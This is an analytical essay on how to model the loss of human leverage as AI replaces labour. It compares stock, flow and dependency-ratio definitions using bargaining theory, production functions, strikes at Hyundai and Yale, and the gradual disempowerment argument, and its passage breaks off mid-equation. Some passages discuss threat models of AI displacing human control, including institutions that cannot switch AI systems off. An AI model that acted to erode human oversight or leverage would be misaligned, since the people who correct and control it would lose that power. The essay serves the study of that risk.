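# Human leverage as a stock, a flow or a dependency ratio

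## What human leverage is and why a model must say what kind of quantity it is

Human leverage is people's ability to make a societal system, such as the economy or the state, respond to their interests because they can withhold, or credibly threaten to withhold, something it needs. Workers have it over an employer who cannot run the plant without them, and taxpayers have it over a government that depends on their taxes. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence to weaken this leverage, since a system that gets its labour and decisions from machines has less reason to respond to people. Anyone modelling the loss has to choose whether to treat leverage as a stock that fills and drains, a flow of influence that people use each year, or a dependency ratio that tracks how much the system currently needs people. The choice affects how fast leverage falls in the model and whether it can recover.

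### A strike at Hyundai

In the summer of 2026, more than 40,000 workers went on strike at Hyundai's three big South Korean plants. It was their union's first general strike in ten years, according to *Голяма стачка в Hyundai*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The strikers wanted more pay, a later retirement age and guarantees that they would not lose their jobs to AI. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas, and plans to start using Atlas at its plant in the US state of Georgia in 2028. In *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, Lee (2026) used the word "leverage" for the threat of a strike.

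Atlas still does some jobs badly, such as laying cable harnesses, fitting delicate trim clips and handling flexible rubber seals, according to 24 Chasa. Hyundai would not have to dismiss anyone once the robot improves. It could stop filling the posts of people who retire, as the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita points out in *Atlas jeszcze nie pracuje, ale już wywołał konflikt w fabrykach Hyundaia*. Hyundai and its striking workers have since reached a settlement, as Carscoops' *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs* (2026) reported in August.

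In ordinary speech, "leverage" covers several quantities that would change at different times if robots eventually came to the Korean plants as well. The output that Hyundai would lose in a strike would fall as soon as robots could keep the lines running. The union's membership would fall over many years as workers retired. The skill of the people who used to lay cable harnesses would fade some time after they stopped doing it. The pressure that the union actually applies might rise for a while, as it did in 2026, when workers struck partly over robots that had not yet arrived.

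In office work, the number of AI tools an employer has installed may be a poor guide to how much it still needs its staff, because the tools may replace some workers' tasks and add to others'. Clerical and technical workers at Yale University rallied in October 2026 after 14 months of contract talks, and their bargaining officer told the university to prepare for a strike. One library assistant in Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* (2026) said that the new AI tools "directly compete with the work that I do". An assistant in the physics department said that the tools her department tried wrote "word salad" emails and often doubled the clerks' work.

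### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the worry in general terms in *Gradual Disempowerment*, their name for the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people step by step, without a sudden takeover. They argue that these systems serve people fairly well at present partly because people control them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The rest of the control is implicit. An economy that runs on human labour pays wages, which people spend on things they want. A state that taxes its citizens and recruits its soldiers and officials from among them has to avoid antagonising too many of them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit part matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

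They put US consumer spending at around 70% of GDP and payments to labour at around 60%, a share that has held for over a century. As a comparison for states, they use "rentier" states, which live on oil revenue or similar rents and can act more independently of their citizens because they hardly need to tax them. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can carry an ideology, it might survive the harm it does to people.

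Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI takes over labour and thinking, these systems will need people less, so the implicit pull towards human interests will weaken. Explicit control will weaken too, since a strike works only against an employer who needs the strikers. If the state taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, citizens would have money, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the state would have gained leverage over its citizens, and they think the process could become effectively irreversible.

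This argument gives a direction (less need, less influence) but not a speed. That is enough for a verbal argument, but an equation needs a defined quantity, and the text suggests several. Kulveit and colleagues write that unions lose leverage "because of the presence of AI alternatives", which suggests a quantity that drops as soon as the alternatives exist. Elsewhere they write of the erosion of human influence and the accumulation of AI influence, which suggests a quantity that builds up and wears down. In their milder scenario, relative disempowerment, people lose *relative* economic influence, which is a share, and the metrics they propose mix shares of GDP with amounts of spending. Other texts on AI risk are just as imprecise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that people who lose economic leverage also lose political and social influence, without defining leverage or influence as a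 quantity.

### What the definition includes and leaves out

Leverage, as defined here, is an ability, and people can have an ability without using it. Philosophers often treat power the same way. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes power-over as, roughly, the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do, whether or not anyone exercises it. For example, in October 2026, city workers in Oakland, California, authorised a strike over AI safeguards with 94.1% of the vote, according to *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία*, a report by the Greek business site newmoney. Their demands included a guarantee that nobody would lose a job because of AI. The city then agreed to retrain or reassign workers whom automation threatens, and the union postponed the strike it had planned for 5 November. A model that counted only days on strike would have recorded no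 leverage, even though the workers got a response without carrying out the planned strike.

Human leverage is narrower than power-over, because it comes from withholding something the other party needs. An invading army has power over a government that needs nothing from it, but it doesn't have leverage in this sense. Leverage is also narrower than influence. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. People could lose all their leverage and still escape disenfranchisement, at least for a time, if laws, habits or the design of the AI systems kept institutions responsive to them. Much of the gradual disempowerment debate is about whether institutions would stay responsive once people had no leverage, so a model should keep leverage and influence separate rather than settle that question by definition.

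Leverage differs from welfare for a similar reason. People can live comfortably under a system that would run just as well without their cooperation, and people in miserable jobs can have a lot of leverage if their work is essential.

Wealth is harder to separate from leverage, because people can withhold money. But in what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep their purchasing power, through ownership of capital or state payments, while their share of economic decisions shrinks. A rich customer has leverage over a shop that needs her business. If the shop starts selling mainly to machines, she is as rich as before, but the shop has less reason to please her. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

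People can also keep formal rights after losing the leverage behind them. Elections might continue while politicians turn to AI systems to learn what the law is and how to write it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same gap in an organisation that may keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, but find this hard to do because it has no workable alternative. Rights do affect leverage, since a legal right to strike makes a threat to strike more credible. They therefore belong in a model as causes of leverage, because a model that counted them as leverage itself would miss cases where people keep a right but lose the leverage behind it.

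### Stocks, flows and auxiliary variables

System dynamics, a modelling method that Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s, has a vocabulary for these differences. A stock is a quantity that exists at a moment and changes only through inflows and outflows. A flow is a quantity per unit of time. Sterman (2009), in *Stocks and Flows*, a textbook chapter, uses a bathtub: the water in the tub is the stock, and the tap and the drain are the flows. In symbols, for a stock $S$,

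$$S(t) = S(t_0) + \int_{t_0}^{t} [\text{inflow}(s) - \text{outflow}(s)]\,ds$$

or equivalently $dS/dt = \text{inflow} - \text{outflow}$. To take invented numbers, a tub that holds 100 litres, with 10 litres a minute coming in and 12 going out, loses 2 litres a minute and is empty after 50 minutes. A bank balance works in the same way, with deposits and withdrawals. So does public debt, which is a stock in dollars, while the yearly deficit is a flow in dollars per year.

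People often misjudge how a stock responds to its flows. If a tap runs at 15 litres a minute and the drain removes 12, turning the tap down to 13 slows the rise in the water level but doesn't stop it. Sterman, in *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, cites earlier findings that even highly educated adults miss this because they assume that the level must follow the inflow. He tested MIT graduate students before and after an introductory system dynamics course, and they did better afterwards. The same mistake is easy to make with skills. If a trade trains fewer apprentices this year than last, the number of qualified people still grows as long as the newcomers outnumber those who leave.

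Stocks give a system memory. The United States banned lead paint in 1978, but Sterman notes that the lead already on the walls stayed there, because a ban on new paint stops the inflow without affecting the outflow. Stocks also create delays, which are processes whose output lags their input. An office block, for example, spends years in a stock of unfinished buildings between the decision to build it and the day tenants move in. Stocks don't have to be physical. Sterman counts beliefs and morale as stocks, so a modeller could also count the trust that holds a union together.

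Many useful quantities are neither stocks nor flows. Sterman's example is food per person, which a modeller computes by dividing the food available by the population. It depends only on the current values of those two quantities, so if the food supply halves today, so does food per person. System dynamics modellers call such a quantity an auxiliary variable.

Stocks and flows form a feedback loop when a stock affects its own inflow or outflow. In Sterman's population model, a larger population has more births, which increases it further, but it also has less food per person, which slows growth. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop directly relevant to leverage. When firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they invest less in learning it. Fewer people can then do it well, which makes automation more attractive and reduces that investment further.

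### The freeze test and its limit

To tell stocks from flows, one can imagine that all activity stops for an instant and ask which quantities still have a value. The Systems Thinker's *Step-By-Step Stocks and Flows* uses the example of a conference room: if time stopped, one could still count the people in it, but nobody would be moving in or out. In a Hyundai plant stopped the same way, one could still count stocks such as the union's members, the money in its strike fund and the robots on the floor. Cars produced per day and hours of work withheld per month would have no value at that instant, because they are flows.

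The share of workstations that only a person can staff can also be measured in the frozen plant, by counting those stations and dividing by the total. In this it resembles the union's membership, but it is a ratio and has no inflow or outflow of its own. The test therefore identifies flows but cannot by itself distinguish a stock from a ratio of stocks.

For that, one has to ask how the quantity can change. Membership changes only when people join or leave, but the share of workstations that need a person can change while everyone stays. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 900 of a plant's 1,000 stations need a person. The plant already has enough robots to staff the other 100 and several hundred more. One night the company installs software that lets the robots lay cable harnesses, the job at 300 of the 900 stations. By morning the share has dropped from 0.9 to 0.6, although nobody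 has left or forgotten any skills. The example is plausible, as 24 Chasa lists near-instant retraining by software update among the robot's advantages.

Names are an unreliable guide to what kind of quantity a variable is. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of how people lose skills when they delegate work to AI, contains a "delegation rate" that is mathematically a stock. It is the share of tasks that people hand over, from 0 to 1. Because it is not measured per unit of time, it is not a flow, and "delegation fraction" would be a better name. Although it looks like a ratio, it is not an auxiliary variable like food per person, because the model gives it its own differential equation, in which delegation grows from its present level when the AI is more capable than the human.

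### Three candidates and three tests

A modeller could define human leverage in any of three ways. As a dependency ratio, it is the share of its output, from 0 to 1, that a system would lose if people withdrew for a stated period. As a stock, it is the accumulated skills, organisation and institutions that let people act together or do the work themselves. As a flow, it is the influence that people actually use per year.

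Three tests can help a modeller choose between them. The first is that both sides of an equation must have the same units, as must any terms added together, so a model cannot add a share to an amount per year. The second is delay, meaning how long leverage takes to fall after machines become able to do the work. The third is reversibility. If Hyundai took the robots out again, would the union's leverage return at once, slowly as people retrained and reorganised, or not at all?

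## Leverage as a dependency ratio

On the simplest view, people's leverage over a system is whatever the system would lose now if they withdrew. The past matters only through its effect on the present. If Hyundai could run its Korean plants with robots alone, its workers there would have no leverage, however large their union, but they would regain it as soon as the robots broke down.

### Power as the other side's dependence

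Sociologists have thought about power in this way for over sixty years. Emerson, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), located power in the relation between two parties rather than in either of them. He defined B's power over A as the amount of resistance from A that B could potentially overcome, and he set it equal to A's dependence on B:

$$P_{BA} = D_{AB}$$

A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants what B controls and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere. A university lecture on the theory, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, gives the example of a professor (A) who wants research money from a foundation (B). If a second foundation starts to fund the same kind of research, the first has less power over the professor, even if its money and staff are unchanged. Hasenour and Harrell, in a summary of later research on social exchange, write that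 this tradition treats power "not as a static possession" but as a feature of the relationship.

For human leverage, A is the economy or the state, B is the people, and AI corresponds to the second foundation. Emerson's theory therefore supports Kulveit and colleagues' claim that unions lose leverage when AI alternatives appear. It also implies that they can lose it before anyone loses a job, because A's dependence falls once an alternative is available, whether or not A uses it.

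Bargaining theory in economics reaches a similar conclusion and puts numbers on it. Suppose that a firm and its workers can together produce 100. Without the workers the firm could make $f$, and without the firm the workers could earn $u$. If the two sides split the gain from cooperating equally, which is the simplest version of the Nash bargaining solution, the workers receive

$$w = u + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - f - u)$$

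Suppose, with invented numbers, that the workers could earn 20 elsewhere. If the firm can make nothing without them, they get 60. If the firm could make 60 with machines, they get 30, even though they are as productive as before and the firm never uses the machines. The formula also includes the workers' own dependence. If their prospects elsewhere get worse, $u$ falls, and so does their pay. Emerson likewise treated the relation as reciprocal, with how far B can push A depending also on how badly B needs A.

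Leverage depends on when the alternative would become available. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that when the two sides settle to avoid delay, the split depends on what each gets while the dispute goes on. An alternative that means leaving the relationship for good only sets a limit, and has no effect unless it is better than the deal on offer. Robots that can keep a line running during a strike would therefore weaken a union at every negotiation, while a robot plant that would take three years to build would only cap what the union could ask for.

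### What a strike in one industry stops elsewhere

In the 1980s sociologists tried to measure this kind of dependence for whole industries. Luca Perrone wanted to know how much power workers get from their place in the economy. *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983), his first article on the subject, tried to explain how readily workers strike. According to a post on the blog of the publisher PM Press, he measured workers' "disruptive potential" with the input-output tables of Italy's statistical office.

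An input-output table lists how much each industry buys from every other. Assuming each industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, the table shows how far a stoppage would spread. Suppose steelmaking accounts for 2% of a country's output, and industries that cannot work without steel account for another 18%. With no imported or stored steel, a strike by the steelworkers would stop 20% of output, ten times their industry's own share.

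Perrone found that disruptive potential had some effect on wages but little on how often workers struck. PM Press suggests that this may have been because of the power such workers held in reserve. If so, the finding fits the idea of leverage as an ability, because employers who know what a strike would cost have a reason to raise wages before it starts. But this was not the result Perrone had expected, and an effect on wages alone only partly supports a dependence measure.

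Wallace, Griffin and Rubin (1989) applied the approach to American industries in *The Positional Power of American Labor*. *Structural Leverage at Work* (2026), a paper given at a conference in August, extends it from industries to occupations by combining US input-output tables with data on who works where. It separates positional power from market power, which comes from scarce skills that are hard to replace, and from associational power, which comes from collective organisation.

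Input-output tables record what industries bought but not what they could have used instead. Steelworkers' measured positional power would therefore stay the same even if robots that could replace all of them stood ready in a warehouse. A measure of dependence has to combine position with replaceability. A pure dependence measure leaves out organisation, which is a separate source of power.

### A formula for dependence

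The dependency ratio $d$ does combine the two. For a withdrawal of length $T$, it is

$$d_T = \frac{Y_{\text{with}} - Y_{\text{without}}}{Y_{\text{with}}}$$

Here $Y_{\text{with}}$ is the output over that period if people carry on as usual, and $Y_{\text{without}}$ is the output over the same period if they withdraw at its start. This formula is a construction for the present purpose, as are the examples worked from it below. (Demographers use the name "dependency ratio" for something else, the number of children and old people per person of working age.)

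If a plant would make 1,000 cars in a month with its workers and 400 without them, $d$ is 0.6. The units cancel, so $d$ is a pure number. It is an auxiliary variable because it depends only on present conditions, such as how many robots the plant has and what they can do.

Anyone who uses the formula has to specify who withdraws, what they withhold and what counts as output. People can withhold labour, spending, taxes or military service, and $d$ may differ for each. For a state, the relevant output might be its revenue. A government funded by oil can then have a low $d$ even if its citizens do nearly all the country's other work.

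### Why labour's share of income is a poor substitute

Labour's share of income, as reported in the national accounts, does not measure $d$, because wages reflect what the last hour of work adds to output, whereas $d$ depends on what all the hours together add.

A standard production function shows how far apart the two can be. Let $h$ be the amount of human labour and $k$ the amount of machinery, including AI:

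$$Y = \left[0.1\,h^{\rho} + 0.9\,k^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter $\rho$ sets the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, which measures how easily machines and people can replace each other. With $h = k = 1$, output is 1 and, if people earn what their last hour adds, their share of income is 10%, whatever the value of $\rho$.

If everybody stops working, $h$ falls to 0. Under perfect substitution ($\rho = 1$), output falls to 0.9 and the loss is 10%, the same as the labour share. At an elasticity of 2 ($\rho = 0.5$), output falls to $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the loss is 19%. At an elasticity of 0.5 ($\rho = -1$), the function becomes $Y = 1/(0.1/h + 0.9/k)$, which goes to 0 as $h$ does, so all output is lost. The same happens at any elasticity of 1 or below.

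The size of the withdrawal matters as well:

| Share of human labour withdrawn | Loss with perfect substitution | Loss at elasticity 2 | Loss at elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 9% | 13.2% | 47.4% |
| 100% | 10% | 19% | 100% |

The labour share predicts the loss from a small withdrawal of labour well in all three economies, but it can be wrong by a factor of ten for a complete withdrawal. The bottom right-hand figure shouldn't be taken too literally, since nobody has measured how an economy behaves as human labour approaches zero, and the elasticity might well change on the way. Still, an economist could not tell the three economies apart from their national accounts alone.

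The labour share can also change while $d$ stays the same. In the economy with an elasticity of 0.5, if the number of people rises tenfold and the machines stay the same, labour's share of income falls from 10% to about 1%, because each extra worker now adds very little. But the economy would still produce nothing without people.

Another problem is that pay partly results from leverage. A strong union can raise wages above what the last hour of work adds, and a dominant employer can hold them below it. A model that used the labour share to measure leverage, and then used leverage to explain wages, would be circular.

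### How long the withdrawal lasts

The length of the stoppage, $T$, changes $d$ a great deal, because replacements take time. A firm whose staff walk out can't install robots by the afternoon, but it may be able to in two years. Suppose that output falls by 90% on the first day, that the loss would shrink to 10% once the firm had done everything it could to replace its workers, and that it closes the gap between the two with a time constant $\tau$, the time in which it gets about 63% of the way. The average loss over a stoppage of length $T$ is then

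$$d_T = 0.1 + 0.8 \cdot \frac{\tau}{T}\left(1 - e^{-T/\tau}\right)$$

For the same firm on the same day, with $\tau$ equal to one year, $d$ is 0.89 for a one-week stoppage, 0.61 for a one-year stoppage and 0.26 for a five-year stoppage.

If output is measured by sales rather than production, $d$ may first rise with $T$ and then fall. A carmaker with a month's worth of finished cars on its lots loses few sales in a one-day strike, but the losses grow as the lots empty.

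The 2022 debate over Russian gas shows how much this matters. Russia had been supplying more than half of Germany's gas imports when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February, and economists tried to estimate what a cut-off would cost Germany. Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022), in *What if?*, put the short-run loss at between 0.5% and 3% of GDP. Krebs (2022), in *Auswirkungen eines Erdgasembargos auf die gesamtwirtschaftliche Produktion in Deutschland*, a study of a gas embargo's effect on German output, put the first-year loss from missing supplies at roughly 3% to 8%, before counting the effect on demand.

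Much of the disagreement was about how fast German firms and households could adapt, by switching fuels, finding other suppliers or importing goods that take a lot of gas to make. If they could not adapt at all, losing 30% of the gas would cut the output of everything that needs gas by 30%. Russia did stop most deliveries over the summer. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) found that Germany cut its gas use by about 20%, bought much of the rest from other countries, and had only a mild recession that winter. Bachmann had worked with Moll and Schularick on the lower estimate, so the paper is not a neutral assessment, but such a mild recession is hard to reconcile with the higher forecasts.

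Germany's dependence on Russian gas would have been far greater if measured over a single freezing week in January, before any of this adjustment. It would have been much smaller over five years, since Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied gas within ten months of the invasion. An analyst would have had to choose a period even to call this dependence "instantaneous", and the same is true of anyone who calls human leverage an instantaneous ratio.

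The right time horizon $T$ depends on the threat. For a strike, $T$ can be no longer than the strikers can hold out without pay. For a company deciding whether to build a plant that needs no people, $T$ is closer to the plant's lifetime. Workers may therefore have a lot of leverage over this year's pay but very little over where the company invests.

### What would be lost if AI could do all the work

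In the invented car plant described earlier, new software let robots lay cable harnesses, and the share of workstations that needed a person dropped overnight from 0.9 to 0.6. If a car has to pass through every station, a strike would still have stopped the line, so the dependency ratio $d$ for a short strike would have stayed at 1 until robots could run the last station. The share of tasks that need a person can fall steadily while dependence stays high and then drops suddenly.

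Restrepo (2025) analyses what lies beyond that point in *We Won't Be Missed*, a theoretical paper on growth with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as computers being able to do all economically valuable work. He divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. As computing power grows, the economy automates all bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some supplementary work. Output eventually becomes the sum of a contribution from computing power and a contribution from people.

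In a sum of that kind, people and computers are perfect substitutes, so losing the people removes only what they themselves contribute. If people contribute 1 unit and computers 9, $d$ is 0.1. The economy has moved from the right-hand column of the table above to the left-hand one, and the loss from a complete withdrawal has fallen from 100% to 10%. The loss keeps falling as computers contribute more. If they contribute 999 units, $d$ is 0.001.

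People need not become poor in this model. Their wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do their work, which is above zero, while labour's share of GDP goes to zero because everything else grows so much. They could earn a living even if it would make little difference to anyone else if they all stopped working. In the bargaining example above, this would mean that the firm's alternative $f$ is very close to what it makes with the workers.

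Restrepo's result describes a long-run limit and assumes that computers can do every kind of valuable work and that computing power keeps expanding. If humans still had to do even one piece of bottleneck work, for example because the law required it, people who could withhold that work would keep a high $d$. The model also covers only output, so it does not settle whether a state would still need people for something else, such as accepting its authority.

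### Proposed metrics and a missing index

Most proposed measures of gradual disempowerment are ratios, but few are dependency ratios. Kulveit and colleagues suggest labour's share of GDP, AI's share of GDP and the share of corporate decisions that AI makes. The first two have the weakness just described, as they measure what people and machines earn. The third measures who makes the decisions, which can differ from how much a company depends on people. AI might make 95% of a company's decisions while nothing can proceed until a person approves the other 5%. People might also sign every order at a company that could drop them tomorrow and lose nothing.

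*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, objects that many proposed metrics do not separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, programmers who have AI write all their code may be getting more of what they want. To test whether people merely rubber-stamp AI decisions, the post suggests sending them cases they ought to reject and seeing whether they do. This comes closer to measuring dependency than counting signatures does, because the system does not depend on an overseer who would approve anything. One commenter replied that the test would overlook institutional reasons for failure, such as staff who spot a problem but don't act on it for fear of liability.

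*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture and tries to build in a similar safeguard. One component is the share of decisions about what to show audiences that people make with "meaningful human oversight", weighted by each channel's reach. Oversight counts only if people have the authority to override the algorithm and records show that they do so more often than a set minimum. Another component is the share of people's social time that they spend with other people rather than with AI. A third compares the diversity of AI-generated culture with that of human culture, and stays at its maximum of 1 as long as the AI output is at least as varied. This third score could remain high even if human artists and audiences no longer had any influence on what the AI produced.

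*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), recommends that organisations and governments track the human composition of "decisive coalitions" over time. A decisive coalition is, roughly, a group whose members can settle a decision between them. Tracking these coalitions comes closer to measuring dependence, provided that one looks beyond the headcount. Suppose a board has nine AI members and one human. If it decides by majority, the AI members can settle everything without the human, whereas if it must be unanimous, no decision can pass without her. The board is 10% human in both cases, but $d$, measured in decisions that the board could no longer take without her, is 0 under majority rule and 1 under unanimity.

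Other work measures what AI does to individuals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a "disempowerment index" for a person who takes advice from an AI system as the value the person could have secured alone, judged by their original goals, minus the value they can expect with the adviser. Like $d$, the index compares outcomes with and without something, but it removes the AI and counts the loss or gain to the person. It is also a difference in value rather than a share, so adding it to $d$ or averaging the two would make no sense. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale study of real conversations with AI assistants, examines whether people end up with false beliefs, among other things, and found users treating the AI as an authority figure. A population could score badly on either measure while the economy still depended on its labour.

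David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours in an interview recorded in August 2025 that his co-author Deger Turan and others "are trying to make the Gradual Disempowerment Index", a single index meant to bring some of this together. In July 2026 Metaculus, the forecasting platform Turan runs, listed indexes on the spread of AI, readiness for AGI by 2030 and threats to US democracy, but none on disempowerment. Nobody appears to have published an index under that name elsewhere, although the project may still be going on. *Tracking AI Influence*, an independent website, gathers indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and other parts of society.

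Duvenaud said such an index is hard to build because one has to define what it means for a group to want something and make claims about what would happen under other circumstances. He also doubted that the fraction of people in work was the right thing to ask about. The dependency ratio avoids the first difficulty, because one can estimate lost output without knowing what the strikers want. It still requires claims about what would happen under other circumstances. Statisticians can publish the labour share every quarter, but they can observe $Y_{\text{without}}$ only when people actually withdraw, and all of humanity has never done that.

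### Indispensable but powerless

The main objection to equating leverage with dependence is that people can be indispensable and still have almost no power. Slave plantations depended on enslaved workers for nearly everything they produced. As Wiblin notes in his summary of the interview, ordinary people had almost no control over their governments for most of history, even though those governments relied on them for labor and soldiers. If leverage were simply $d$, enslaved workers and medieval peasants would have had a great deal of power.

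Leverage depends partly on whether people can withdraw together or only one at a time. A plantation owner could do without any one worker, so $d$ was close to zero for each person acting alone, even though it was close to 1 for all of them together. Unorganised factory workers were in a similar position whenever others were waiting to take their jobs. Emerson listed coalition formation among the ways a weaker party can correct an imbalance of power, since people who act together deprive the stronger party of its alternatives.

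Refusal can also hurt people more than it hurts the other side. In the bargaining formula, suppose the owner can make nothing without the workers ($f = 0$), and violent punishment makes refusal as bad for the workers as losing 100 ($u = -100$). Then $w = -100 + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 + 100) = 0$, so the workers get nothing even though the owner depends on them completely.

Dependence may even invite coercion. Domar (1970), in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*, argued that where land was plentiful and labour scarce, free workers would leave to farm for themselves, so landowners could not profit from them and had a motive to hold them by force. If he was right, a rise in $d$ can make the powerful more willing to take away people's ability to withdraw. A model in which leverage always rises with dependence would wrongly predict that people gain leverage in such cases.

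When that ability returns, though, high dependence can quickly turn into leverage. In *Black Reconstruction in America*, Du Bois (1935) described the flight of enslaved people to the Union army during the American Civil War as a general strike that eventually involved perhaps half a million people. He argued that they helped decide the war by moving their labour from the Confederacy to the Union. The South had relied on their work just as heavily before the war, but now there was an army within reach that might take them in.

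Defenders of the dependency ratio can therefore keep it as a ceiling on leverage. A system that would lose a fraction $d$ of its output if people withdrew has no reason, on grounds of output alone, to give up more than that to keep them. People may get much less than the ceiling, as enslaved workers did, but they can't get more by withholding their work. The ceiling is enough for the gradual disempowerment argument. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even abusive systems in the past relied on people, which left those people some influence. AI could remove that reliance, and if $d$ falls to zero, a strike won't reduce output, however well organised it is.

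People whom the economy no longer needs might still get their way by causing trouble. Duvenaud expects that if 30% or 40% of people had nothing but free time, states would be unable to tolerate protest under today's rules and would restrict it. Blocking roads is mostly power to harm rather than power to withhold, so it falls outside leverage as defined here. A modeller could include it by counting public order as an output that a state needs from its citizens. Citizens would then have a high $d$ for order and a low $d$ for production, until the state could use machines to keep order as well.

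As a ceiling, $d$ describes only how much it would hurt if people carried out a threat to withdraw. The formula omits the things that determine whether they can carry it out, such as unions, strike funds and legal rights, which people build up over years.

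## Leverage as a stock of skills, organisation and institutions

A union that goes on strike draws on members it recruited years ago, a fund it filled slowly and a legal right that earlier workers fought for. On the stock view, people have leverage because of what they have built up. Stocks drain slowly, so people should keep some leverage after the conditions that let them build it are gone. If robots could do every job at Hyundai's Korean plants tomorrow, the union would still have its members and its money next month.

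### Assets that nobody can buy

The clearest account of such stocks comes from business strategy. Jay Barney, a management scholar, argued in 1986 that firms buy the resources they compete with, so they earn unusually high profits only if they are lucky or know something that others don't. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, replied that many of a firm's most important assets have no market. A firm has to earn its dealers' loyalty or a reputation for quality through years of consistent policy. It can change its research budget in a day, but its know-how takes much longer to respond.

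The same is true of the organisations that give people leverage. A government can hire a thousand officials, but it cannot buy the knowledge of how a ministry works or the habit of refusing bribes. A profession can pay for advertising, but the public trusts its judgement because of how its members have behaved. An employer could set up and fund a staff association, but workers would have little reason to believe it was on their side.

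Building skills, organisation and institutions faster takes more resources. Dierickx and Cool illustrate this with a British lord who tells an American that a lawn as fine as his takes five centuries of care. They also give the example of a business degree, where students may learn less in one year than in two, even if the school doubles everything except the time. A trainee surgeon likewise has to wait for rare cases, however many teachers the hospital hires. In a civil service, a sudden intake of novices can overwhelm the experienced staff who have to train them. *Diseconomies of Time Compression* (Costa, Cool and Dierickx, 2018) includes limits on absorption in its stock-and-flow simulation.

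Unions fit this less well. According to Equitable Growth's *The steep path forward for unionization*, the economist Richard Freeman found that past rises in American union membership came in large, sudden bursts. Dierickx and Cool say that many processes of accumulation lack the properties they describe. Members' trust in each other and their experience of disputes may take longer to grow than membership does.

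The bursts may occur partly because a large stock is often easier to add to than a small one, which is another property on Dierickx and Cool's list. A worker has more reason to join a union that already covers half the plant than one with six members. Experienced officials and surgeons train their successors, so a service or profession that has lost most of them will struggle to rebuild even with plenty of money.

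All these stocks erode without upkeep. Union members retire, officials who remember why a rule exists move on, and doctors' knowledge goes out of date. Researchers disagree about why American unions declined. Farber and Western found that most of the fall in the share of private-sector workers in unions between 1973 and 1998 came from employment growing more slowly in the unionised sector than elsewhere. Little of it came from changes in unions' success at organising new workplaces. The Economic Policy Institute puts more weight on the inflow of newly unionised workers. It argues that weak laws let employers defeat organising drives, and that this inflow fell sharply in the 1970s and never recovered.

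Part of the difficulty is that the union membership rate is a ratio of two stocks, members and employees. If 300 of a district's 1,000 workers belong to a union and non-union firms hire another 500, the rate falls from 30% to 20% even though the union has lost no members.

Dierickx and Cool also give what may be the best argument for treating leverage as a stock. They write that, in general, only stocks can make a threat credible, and that the slower the stock decays, the more credible the threat. A company that promises to flood the market if a rival enters can later abandon the promise, but a factory it has already built will still be there. Similarly, an employer may doubt a union leader's promise of a long strike, but has to take it more seriously if the union has a fund with six months' strike pay. Since leverage depends on credible threats to withhold something, a definition that ignored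 such reserves would leave out much of what makes those threats credible.

### An equation for capacity

The simplest equation for a stock of this kind is

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = I - \frac{C}{\tau}$$

Here $C$ is capacity, $I$ is the inflow per year and $\tau$ is the time constant. The term $C/\tau$ is erosion, which removes a fixed fraction of the stock each year. Capacity stops changing when the inflow equals the erosion, so setting the left-hand side to zero gives the equilibrium:

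$$C^* = I\tau$$

Suppose that capacity consists of a country's qualified structural engineers. If, to use invented numbers, 500 people qualify each year and the average career lasts 30 years, the profession settles at 500 people per year × 30 years = 15,000 people.

Now suppose that the intake halves to 250 a year. The new equilibrium is 7,500, and the number of engineers after $t$ years is

$$C(t) = 7{,}500 + 7{,}500\,e^{-t/30}$$

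After one year there are 14,754 engineers, a fall of less than 2%. There are 12,874 after ten years and 10,259 after thirty, by which time 63% of the eventual decline has happened. Someone who looked only at the number of engineers would hardly notice the first year's change, even though the inflow has already halved.

In this equation, a newly qualified engineer is as likely to leave as a 60-year-old. If everyone instead worked for exactly 30 years, the profession would shrink by 250 people a year and reach 7,500 after 30 years. The decline in the early years would be much the same under either assumption.

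The long-run result changes more if engineers learn mainly from other engineers. Suppose that each one trains $g$ newcomers a year, so that the inflow is $gC$. Then

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \left(g - \frac{1}{\tau}\right)C$$

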